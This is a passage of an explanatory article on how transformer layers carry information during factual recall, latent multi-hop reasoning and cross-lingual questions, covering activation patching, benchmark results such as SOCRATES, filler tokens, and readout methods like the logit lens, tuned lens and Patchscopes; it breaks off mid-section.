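# How information moves through transformer layers in multi-hop questions and across languages

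## How information moves through a transformer's layers

A large language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017 that passes the text through a stack of layers. Some prompts call for more than one fact. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model may continue with "Yoko Ono" and never mention John Lennon, the performer who links the song to the answer. Given the start of a French sentence, it may supply a fact in French without writing a word of English. Any step that connects the two facts, or carries a fact from one language to another, must happen within the network's layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have spent several years tracing these internal routes.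 Understanding their experiments requires knowing which parts of a transformer can pass information to which others.

### The residual stream, attention and MLPs

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The name "Pietro Mennea", for example, becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Its value at one position after one layer is a *hidden state*. At the bottom of the stack, the vector holds little more than the token's identity. At the top, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position of the prompt into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the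 prediction.

Each layer makes two additions to the vector. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the update at one position is

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where hˡ is the hidden state after layer l, aˡ is the output of that layer's attention and mˡ is the output of its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes weights over the positions in the text, then adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Many researchers treat this as a lookup table in which each row of the first matrix tests for a pattern and, if the pattern is present, the matching column of the second matrix is added to the stream. If the pattern is "this is Michael Jordan",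 the column might add "basketball". This picture is idealised because, as *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) acknowledges, real models spread their features across many neurons. The paper uses Jordan's name to distinguish two jobs that MLPs do, combining features and recalling facts.

### What can reach what

In models of this kind, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, which becomes a weight of zero when the scores are converted to weights. Within a pass, information also moves only upward through the layers, so layer 10 takes in layer 9's output but cannot affect layer 9. A change to a hidden state can therefore affect only higher layers, at the same position or later ones.

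*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) gives the example of two prompts, "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is". The hidden states at "Mozart's" are identical in both prompts at every layer, because the differing word comes later. Those states therefore can't favour Maria in one prompt and Leopold in the other. At most, they can contain facts about Mozart that include both parents.

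Word order therefore determines what information is available at each position. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", both relations come before the song's title, so the model could in principle resolve the whole question at the position of "Imagine". In "Imagine's performer's spouse", the title comes first, so neither relation is available at that position.

### Activation patching

The attention mask determines which positions can influence which others. Finding out which of these influences actually occur requires an intervention. The basic intervention is activation patching, which compares three runs of the model.

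- The clean run processes an ordinary prompt, say "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The experimenter records all the hidden states.
- The corrupted run damages the input, for example by adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model will probably lose the answer.
- The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its clean value and lets the computation carry on from there.

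If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that one state carries something the answer depends on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measure this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* as the indirect effect, which is the probability of the right answer in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

The swap can also be done in reverse. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) copies a corrupted state into the clean run and measures how much probability the right answer loses. A large loss shows that the original state was necessary for the answer, whereas recovering the answer by copying a clean state into a corrupted run shows only that the state is sufficient, at least in that corrupted run. If a network has spare routes to the same answer, restoring a state can easily recover the answer even though corrupting that state in a clean run barely lowers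 the answer's probability.

### How a model recalls one fact

Meng and colleagues ran their three-run experiment on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. This strong effect at the subject, in the middle layers, was a new finding, whereas strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, were expected. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at the subject, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. The team hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers look up memorised properties of the subject while processing its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result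 to the end of the prompt.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) turned this into a three-step account that most later work starts from. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, a 28-layer model, mostly by cutting connections and checking what stopped working. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

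The account begins with subject enrichment, in which early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state of its last token, without information about the question that follows. Geva and colleagues converted the subject's hidden state in the upper layers into its 50 top-scoring tokens and found that nearly half were words that appear alongside the subject in Wikipedia. Zeroing out ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

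Next, the relation ("is owned by") passes to the last position. When the team blocked the last position from attending to the non-subject tokens, the probability of the answer fell by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but in higher layers. So the relation arrives before the subject's information.

In the last step, attention heads in the upper layers extract "Apple" from the enriched subject representation and add it at the final position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one layer's attention output at that position had the eventual answer as its top-scoring token. The heads are not simply copying, because the answer ranked around thousandth on average in the subject's hidden state.

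The outline has held up since. The details have become a good deal messier.

Extraction seems to add up contributions from many components rather than retrieve the answer in a single lookup. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the model Pythia-2.8B. Some attention heads attend to the subject and promote things related to it, like Italy and Rome. Other heads attend to "country of" and promote countries, more or less regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also promote countries in general. "Italy" wins because all these contributions add up, though most of the components could not produce it alone. Subject heads also promote attributes that don't fit the question. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

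Recall also happens outside the subject's position. In Llama 2 7B, Yu and colleagues found a second round of enrichment and extraction at the relation and at the last token. The lower layers, roughly 7 to 20, turn an entity into its features. Deeper layers, roughly 20 to 31, combine those features with the relation, so that "Mozart's features" plus "mother" gives "Maria". When the relation comes after the subject, this combination has to happen at a later position, because the causal mask prevents the subject's position from attending to the relation.

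Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, report that attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recalling facts than the MLPs do in the Qwen family (including a DeepSeek model built on Qwen), unlike in GPT and LLaMA models. The evidence is mixed. Restoring the early attention outputs had a large effect, but severing them, by holding them at their corrupted values, had little. Attention's importance reappeared only in a blunter test that zeroed each module's output. Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the severing method, which is plausible, but the tests used 100 facts per model and the four models in their main comparison have at most 1.5 billion parameters.

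The largest amendment comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For 2,000 facts each in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly. They first found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the subject's hidden state, use it in all later layers, and still get the right answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. They then substituted a different entity's hidden states in as many of the layers below that point as they could without losing the right answer. The remaining layers formed a path, which almost always included more than one layer. A third of the LLaMA paths and 79% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer. For about 80% of the facts in both models, there was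 also a second working path, longer and deeper, ending on average around layer 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model ever uses these backup paths without intervention. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a given fact is stored in a given layer.

### Two facts in one pass

A question with several hops is a chain of single facts. Liu and colleagues treat each relation as a function that maps one entity to another:

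eᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ(eᵢ), for i = 0, …, k−1

A k-hop question gives a starting entity e₀ and k relations, and asks for the final entity eₖ. In "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", e₀ is the song, r₀ is *performer*, e₁ is John Lennon, r₁ is *spouse*, and e₂ is Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, an intermediate answer that the prompt doesn't state. Latent multi-hop reasoning means getting from e₀ to eₖ without writing down the bridge entities.

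The formula defines the question but doesn't specify how a model answers it. A model could take a shortcut that skips Lennon and answer Yoko Ono because its training text often mentions her near the song.

But if the model does go hop by hop, the one-way flow of information through its layers causes a problem. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a reason why models fail two-hop questions even when they can answer each half. Suppose a 32-layer model stores the fact "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" in the MLPs of layers 5 to 15 (the numbers are illustrative). At the position of "Imagine", the model works out the performer by layer 16. At layer 18, after the layers that store the spouse fact, attention carries "John Lennon" to the last position, where the model has to produce its answer.

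Information about Lennon reaches the last position too late for the model to look up the second fact. Layers 5 to 15, which store that fact, have already run there on a vector that didn't contain Lennon. Layers 19 to 32 receive the information about Lennon but don't store the fact, so the model can't combine the two facts even though it has both.

The model could avoid this problem by resolving the bridge entity sooner, or by storing the second fact again in higher layers, which uses up parameters. Each further hop makes the problem harder, since each lookup has to finish below the layers that serve the next one. The deeper backup paths that Hochman and colleagues found might be the second copy of the fact. However, their experiments start from a subject that is in the prompt and so present from the bottom layer. They don't show that the model could still retrieve facts about an entity that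 first appears at layer 18.

A failure close to the toy case occurs in Llama 2 7B. For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the right answer is Leopold and the bridge entity is Maria. Yu and colleagues looked at 568 questions of this type about people, and in 42.4% of them the model favoured the bridge entity over the right answer. In these failures, attention drew heavily on the "mother" position at around layer 28, which left only layers 28 to 31 to apply "spouse". The second lookup still partly took place, whereas in the toy model it either happens fully or not at all. It raised the probability of the right answer, but raised the bridge entity's probability more.

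Writing the steps out removes this obstacle. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the tokens of his name enter at the bottom of the stack at new positions. Layers 5 to 15 then run with the name available, and the lookup works as it does for any single-fact question, though the model still has to write the correct bridge entity. A high layer's result can reach a lower layer only by being written as output and read back as input. Experimenters can imitate this within a single pass by copying a late hidden state into an earlier layer, which is called back-patching, but Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to be far more effective for getting more answers right.

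Whether real models keep to the hop-by-hop order in the first place is in dispute. Liu and colleagues argue that they often don't.

### The same fact in French

A similar problem of ordering arises across languages. The French prompt "La langue maternelle d'Angela Merkel est l'" should continue with "allemand", while the English equivalent should continue with "German".

A model could store the French fact separately, as an association learned from French text. Or it could convert the question into a form shared by all its languages, retrieve the answer in that form, and convert it back into French in the upper layers. The shared form might be neutral between languages, or it might be closer to English if English dominated the training text. Studies that decode hidden states often describe three phases that roughly match this conversion, retrieval and conversion back.

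If languages share a store of facts, a fact the model learned in one language is available in the others. But converting between a language and the common form takes layers, and is subject to the same ordering constraint as hops. If a French question reaches the common form only after the layers that hold the fact, the model will fail in French on a question it gets right in English. If the answer emerges too late for the remaining layers to turn it into French, the model might print the English word "German" in the middle of a French sentence.

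### Decodable, used, computed

Suppose someone reads the English word "German" off a hidden state halfway through the French prompt and concludes that the model was processing the prompt in English at that layer. This involves three separate claims, which need different evidence.

Information is **decodable** if some tool can recover it from the hidden state. Such tools include the logit lens (the model's own output layer, applied early), Patchscopes (a second prompt in which the model describes the state in words) and trained classifiers. The result depends on the tool as well as the state. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on the outputs of attention heads and identified which of five relations a sentence expressed with up to 91% accuracy. They also traced which heads and words each classification depended on,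 but note that this explains the classifier's decision, not the language model's computation. Failure to decode information is also weak evidence that it is absent. Hochman and colleagues applied Patchscopes along the paths they had found and recovered the subject's full name in only 12.9% of cases in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen, even though all of those paths led to the right answer.

Information at a given point is **used** if the output depends on it, which only an intervention can show. If the intervention doesn't change the output, that is weak evidence that the information is unused, because a backup route may have taken over or the information may already have moved to another position. Geva and colleagues blocked windows of several layers at a time to address the second possibility.

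**Computed** means that the layer produced the information. This is the hardest of the three to establish. Layers add to the residual stream, so what layer 6 writes may still be readable at layer 20, and attention can bring in an answer from another position. If restoring a state brings the answer back, that shows the information passes through the state, but not where it came from. Meng and colleagues got closer to finding the source by restoring a state while holding the MLPs above it at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those higher up mostly kept it, which suggests that the MLPs in between helped produce the answer.

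Even that leaves open where the fact is stored. Hase and others (2023) found that the best place to edit a fact is often not the place where tracing locates it. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because recall takes several transformations in a row, and an edit works if it changes any stage the model needs. In LLaMA, they also took the subject's hidden state from the layer where its processing was supposedly complete and supplied it to all the layers above, while the layers below received another entity's states. The model still got the answer wrong in 44.5% of cases, because later positions normally also draw on the subject's unfinished states in lower layers.

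## Behavioural tests of answers given without written steps

Models sometimes combine two facts without writing the first one down, but they often fail to do so even when they know both. Any account of a network's internal steps has to explain both the successes and the failures. It is hard to measure how often each happens, because a model can give the right answer without combining the facts, and a badly designed test can make a capable model fail.

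Press and others (2023) named the failure the compositionality gap, defined as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers both single-hop questions correctly. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 two-hop questions for three small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Every model got 19 or 20 right on either hop alone, but 11 to 14 on the combined questions, depending on the model and the phrasing. The models typically stopped at the bridge entity, for instance answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Yu and colleagues found the same mistake in questions about Mozart's mother's spouse.

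Right answers can also mislead, because the model may have taken a shortcut. Consider a prompt that refers to the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth and ends "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". The correct continuation is "the United States", which hosted the Games in 1984, the year she was born. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a model could give this answer without working out the year. In a subject-object shortcut, the model goes straight from Johansson to the United States because the two often appear together in its training text. In a relation-object shortcut, it ignores Johansson and names the United States because that name so often follows "the country of".

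### A test set without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a test set called SOCRATES to block both routes. They took pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped every question whose subject and answer appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. These documents come from six public collections of training text, which are an imperfect substitute for the private training data of commercial models. The strong results on some question types still held in a wider check with Google Search.

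To catch guessing, the team also gave each model versions of the question with key information removed, for example with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. They excluded a question for any model that still answered correctly without that information, or that wrote the intermediate answer before the final one. A model's *latent composability* is the share it answered correctly of the remaining questions whose two component facts it knew. The compositionality gap is instead the share a model gets wrong, without these exclusions.

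The best of the 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored very low without written steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 8.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.6%. When GPT-4o could write out its steps first, a practice known as chain of thought, it reached 92.8%. Without written steps, larger models did only a little better than smaller ones. GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

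Accuracy depended far more on the type of bridge entity than on the model. When the bridge was a country, as in "the name of the national anthem of this person's country of birth", Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall scores are low because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country, so the 8% figure mostly reflects accuracy on birth years and founding years. The filter caused much of this imbalance, since the subjects and answers of some question types often share a document. The 80% figure therefore comes from the small and unusual set of country questions that remained.

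Yang and colleagues speculate that the split arises because training text more often presents facts about countries together, or already combined, which would give the model more practice at joining them. Countries may also be easier to find. The name of a person or university is often a clue to the country, even after the team removed the obvious cases, but not to a year of birth. Such clues would make the first hop easier, but the model would still need to make it.

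Average composability was about three times as high on a comparison set that had nearly the same mix of question types but was not filtered to remove shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also found that, for 85% of the questions in an older test set, Compositional Celebrities, the subject and the answer appeared together at least once in the one public collection of training text they checked.

The team's clearest positive result is also its smallest, and comes from OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers published its training text in order. This let the team confirm that certain subjects and answers never appeared in the same training sequence. At some point in training, the model had learned both single facts for 110 of the unguessable questions, and it answered 13 of these combined questions correctly at some point. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the single facts before the combined answer.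 This order would be expected if the model was putting the facts together, though 13 out of 110 is not many.

### Invented facts

No filter can rule out every shortcut when the training text is private. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They made up 693 chains such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and taught them to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of new text after the main training, or pretraining. The two facts of a chain never appeared in the same document, and each question came in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the models also saw the two-hop question with its answer, to give them a chance to learn the skill, and they were tested on the other 243.

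The models recalled the single facts perfectly and combined them well when they wrote out the steps, but scored at chance when they didn't. In the two open models, the right city was no more probable than a city picked at random from the other test answers.

The order of the layers does not seem to explain the failure. A second fact stored in a lower layer than the first would come too early to be of use, but if the facts were spread evenly through the network, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should have been near 50%. Balesni and colleagues then trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed. They also tried an extra training signal that pushed the hidden state at the end of the bridge's description towards the bridge entity. The model learned to do this for the chains it trained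 on, but not for new ones.

Two changes to the set-up did produce correct answers. The first put both facts in the same training document, but this lets the model learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, the shortcut the experiment was meant to exclude. The second skipped the fine-tuning and stated the facts in the prompt, among ten unrelated chains. Attention can then reach both facts at once, and the model does not have to recall either from memory.

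The most informative version joined an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The answer, Martin Odersky, had to come from pretraining. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It therefore combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it could recall. No text connects Nadia to Odersky, so this is about as strong as behavioural evidence of latent two-hop reasoning can be. However, the test covers only questions in which the invented fact comes first and the real one second.

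Balesni and colleagues suspect that one real fact makes such a difference because the bridge entity has two roles. From "Russ's spouse is Hay" the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output, and from "Hay was born in Showing" it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in the training requires the internal form that leads to the output to resemble the form that works as an input. This would fit the result with Scala, a word that occurs in both roles throughout the pretraining text, whereas Hay the fictional spouse exists only in the fine-tuning data. However, the team does not claim to have explained the contrast, and fine-tuned facts resemble pretrained ones in some ways. For example, both are subject to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer when asked about B.

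The failure with two invented facts is therefore weak evidence about how ordinary models handle ordinary facts, because it may mostly reflect how fine-tuning works.

### Longer chains in newer models

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt went back to real facts and chose chains that nobody would have had reason to write down. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

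Every chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, someone's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number, X, then identifies an element, the Xth US state to join the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title in the year 1900 + X. A further hop can go from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from the prizewinner to a date of birth. For example, one three-hop question asks for the motto of the Xth state to join the union, where X is the atomic number of selenium, so the bridges are 34 and Kansas.

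Greenblatt designed each template to have many possible answers, so that always picking the most common one would score below 5%. He also left out phrases that practically name the person or thing they describe. For example, Andrew Johnson is so often introduced as "the 17th US president" that a question using that phrase has one hop fewer than it appears to. To check the facts themselves, he gave the single hops to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of them correctly. It also answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason in writing. He reports no such check for the other models, so their scores reflect both gaps in knowledge and failures to combine facts, and are not compositionality gaps in the strict sense.

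The models had to give the answer immediately. Greenblatt also tried adding *filler tokens* after the question. These were the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer but give the model more positions to compute at before it responds.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
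| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

The Gemini figures are uncertain because Google offers no way to switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning. To prevent it, Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked the response wrong if any reasoning came back. He thinks there is a slightly less than 10% chance that the model sometimes did hidden reasoning and that its scores are much too high as a result. Hidden reasoning should have made four-hop questions easy, but the model still failed at them. Greenblatt also limited replies to 20 tokens, and lifting the limit made little difference.

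All of Greenblatt's chains pass through numbers, many of them years, which is the kind of bridge that 2024 models failed on in SOCRATES. Gemini 3 Pro's 46% without filler therefore looks like real progress, though the two tests are scored differently and Greenblatt gave the models worked examples in the prompt. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of facts. On a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

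OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to be a larger jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that it answered all 1,000 questions correctly on N-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops and no reasoning tokens. GPT-5.5 got 63% on the same task. The post does not specify what the model looks up, which matters because following a chain through tables in the prompt is much easier than recalling each link. When Greenblatt put a table of all possible answers for each hop into the prompt and repeated it, Opus 4.5 was perfect on two and three hops and above 75% on four.

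Astra may also not have the same constraint as the earlier models. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses a looped transformer, which passes the hidden states through the same layers more than once. If the model identifies the bridge entity late in the first pass, the layers that store the second fact could use it on the next pass. Scores from such a model provide little evidence about how an ordinary transformer fits two lookups into a single pass.

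### The same test across languages

A behavioural test of whether languages share facts can follow the same plan. It needs a fact that the model could have learned in only one language, for example because the only page about a local politician is in Polish. If the model answers correctly in Polish, the experimenter asks the same question in Indonesian. Of the facts the model knows in Polish, the share it can also give in Indonesian corresponds to latent composability. Asking in Polish first avoids counting facts the model never learned as failures of transfer.

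Cross-language tests also allow shortcuts. The model may have seen Indonesian text that mentions the politician, or the answer may be a name spelled the same in both languages, so the model never has to translate it. Teaching the model invented facts in one language would remove the first problem, but it would again be unclear whether fine-tuned facts behave like pretrained ones. A wrong answer in Indonesian could also come from misreading the question, failing to find the fact or failing to put it into Indonesian, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

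### Serial steps or parallel lookups

A right answer to a shortcut-free question shows that the model combined the facts, but not how. The model might find the bridge and then apply the second relation to it, or it might use the second relation to collect likely answers while it is still working out the bridge, and choose among them late. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, since a model that gives "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country may have found the bridge with too few layers left to find the capital, or it may have ignored the word "capital". Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the bridge inside the network instead.

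The gain from filler tokens is just as hard to interpret. The model runs all its layers at each filler position and can attend to the question there, so 300 fillers add a lot of parallel computation. They do not add depth, because they are fixed text and, unlike written steps, carry no results back to the lower layers. The parallel computation could still help with a multi-hop question, for instance if several positions attempt the first lookup and one finishes it in an early enough layer for later layers to do the second.

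Greenblatt's other experiments suggest that models are much better at parallel lookups than at sequential ones. When he asked for sums of two independent facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When he asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds one dependent lookup, Opus 4.5 dropped to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%. Fillers helped with long sums of separate facts as well as with chains, so we cannot tell from this whether they support parallel or sequential work. Repeating the question several times gave a similar boost, perhaps for a different reason, since every word in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy, including relations that come after the subject.

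The finding that fillers help without special training is also fairly new. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reviews earlier studies, which mostly found that models had to learn to use fillers. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), several open models benefited without such training on tasks that included two-hop questions, but only when the fillers came between the question and the answer. This is consistent with the models using the extra positions to process the question, since the causal mask prevents positions before the question from attending to it. However, the largest Qwen 3 model tested improved only from 43% to 47% on the two-hop task and did not improve at addition.

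*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports arithmetic results that complicate this explanation. The benefit depended on the filler, and a list of animals and a sequence of Fibonacci numbers had different effects. Copying hidden states at layers 0 to 30 from one filler's run into the other's recovered over 90% of the difference in performance. In one setting, the gain could not have come from work on the particular question. The paper suggests that the extra tokens may instead shift how the model distributes its attention, or change the positions of the words that follow. Some of the improvement on multi-hop questions could have the same source and so involve no additional lookups, serial or parallel.

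## Decoding intermediate answers from hidden states

If a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" one hop at a time, John Lennon should appear in its hidden states before Yoko Ono. Researchers test this by trying to decode both entities from the hidden states at each layer. They usually report the *earliest decodable layer*, the lowest layer at which a readout method recovers a given entity. The result depends on the method as well as the model, and the three main methods produce errors in different ways.

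### The logit lens

The simplest readout treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes the hidden state after an earlier layer l, normalises it, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p = softmax(W_U norm(hˡ))

The logit lens can work because layers only add to the residual stream. The final state is hˡ plus everything the later layers add, and the lens sets those additions to zero.

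Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens treats the additions from later layers as zero, which is a bad estimate if they are large on average. The encoding also drifts from layer to layer, so a matrix fitted to the last layer may decode an earlier one incorrectly. On a sample passage, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

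The lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many passages and compared them with the averages at the final layer. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the larger model is 75 times the size of the smaller.

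Even an unbiased logit lens would be limited on multi-hop questions, because it only shows which next token the state makes most likely. A state can hold information about Lennon without making "John" a likely next token, and many other names also start with "John". The Jacobian lens, a newer readout, eases the first problem by scoring words the model might output at any later point.

### The tuned lens

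Belrose and colleagues add a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLensˡ(hˡ) = LogitLens(Aˡhˡ + bˡ)

The vector bˡ represents the average of what later layers add, and the matrix Aˡ converts layer l's encoding into the one the final layer uses. Training adjusts only Aˡ and bˡ, while the model stays fixed, to bring the lens's probabilities on ordinary text as close as possible to the model's final probabilities.

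The corrected lens was much less biased and predicted the final output better in every model family Belrose and colleagues tried. They also checked whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, erased them one at a time from the model's own states, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

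The training target is poorly suited to multi-hop questions, though. The correction is trained to match the model's final prediction at each position, so training does little to keep a bridge entity visible where the model is about to output something else. The correction may also decode a state that merely tends to precede some output as a confident prediction of that output, which would make the answer appear too early.

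### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use a language model to put the hidden state into words. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the source prompt, such as the two-hop question, and save the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. Write a separate target prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "x".
3. Run the model on the target prompt, and at a chosen layer overwrite the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one.
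4. Let the model carry on from there, and read the text it generates.

The target prompt determines what kind of information comes out. "The largest city in x" draws out one attribute. A prompt that gives a few names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with "x" leads the model to name and describe whatever entity the patched vector represents. The second run has no access to the source prompt, so anything specific to that prompt must come from the one saved vector. Both lenses are special cases in which the vector goes straight into the last layer, with the tuned lens correcting it first.

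Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method to follow how a model resolves a name. They gave Vicuna 13B the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales" and read the hidden state at the final token. At layers 1 and 2, the generated text described a country in the United Kingdom, which fits "Wales" alone. By layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 it named Diana. Neither lens could show this, because both are unreliable in early layers and only rank single tokens.

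The weakness of Patchscopes is that the model keeps computing after the patch. If the saved vector represents the United States and the target prompt is a question about its largest city, the model can retrieve New York during the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the information can be decoded from the vector with the help of the later computation. Patching at a higher layer also causes some contamination, because later tokens can still attend to the placeholder's original states in the layers below.

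Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much the second run contributes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on invented facts about invented people, then used a copy without this training to describe its hidden states. Patchscopes recovered none of the attributes. When the describing model was also trained on these facts, accuracy rose to between 18% and 47%, depending on the attribute. Li and colleagues then trained only the describing model on the facts, and accuracy was still 24% to 50%. Some of these correct answers were probably luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the result suggests that the describing model often needs only the person's name from the hidden state and supplies the attribute from its own training.

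This matters for multi-hop questions because the same model usually produces the hidden state and decodes it, so the second run can draw on every fact the first run could. A hidden state that represents only the song "Imagine" might lead the model to write "a song by John Lennon". Researchers who search the generated text for the bridge entity would then record Lennon as decodable at a layer where the model had identified only the song.

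Lenient scoring adds to the problem. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched each state into every layer of the target run and counted an attribute as recovered if any output mentioned it within 20 tokens. With so many attempts, common answers will sometimes appear by chance. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes of their invented people, Patchscopes still got 24% of favourite sports and 27% of favourite board games right, while the same model given the question as plain text got 3% and 0%. They attribute this to the small number of common sports and games and to the many outputs that could count as a hit.

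### Testing each hop separately

The first large test of this kind on two-hop questions used the logit lens. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang and colleagues gave three sizes of LLaMA-2 a set of 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. At the last token of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'", they computed an entity recall score, the log-probability that the logit lens assigns to the first token of the bridge entity's name:

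EntRecˡ = log softmax(W_U norm(hˡ))[first token of the name]

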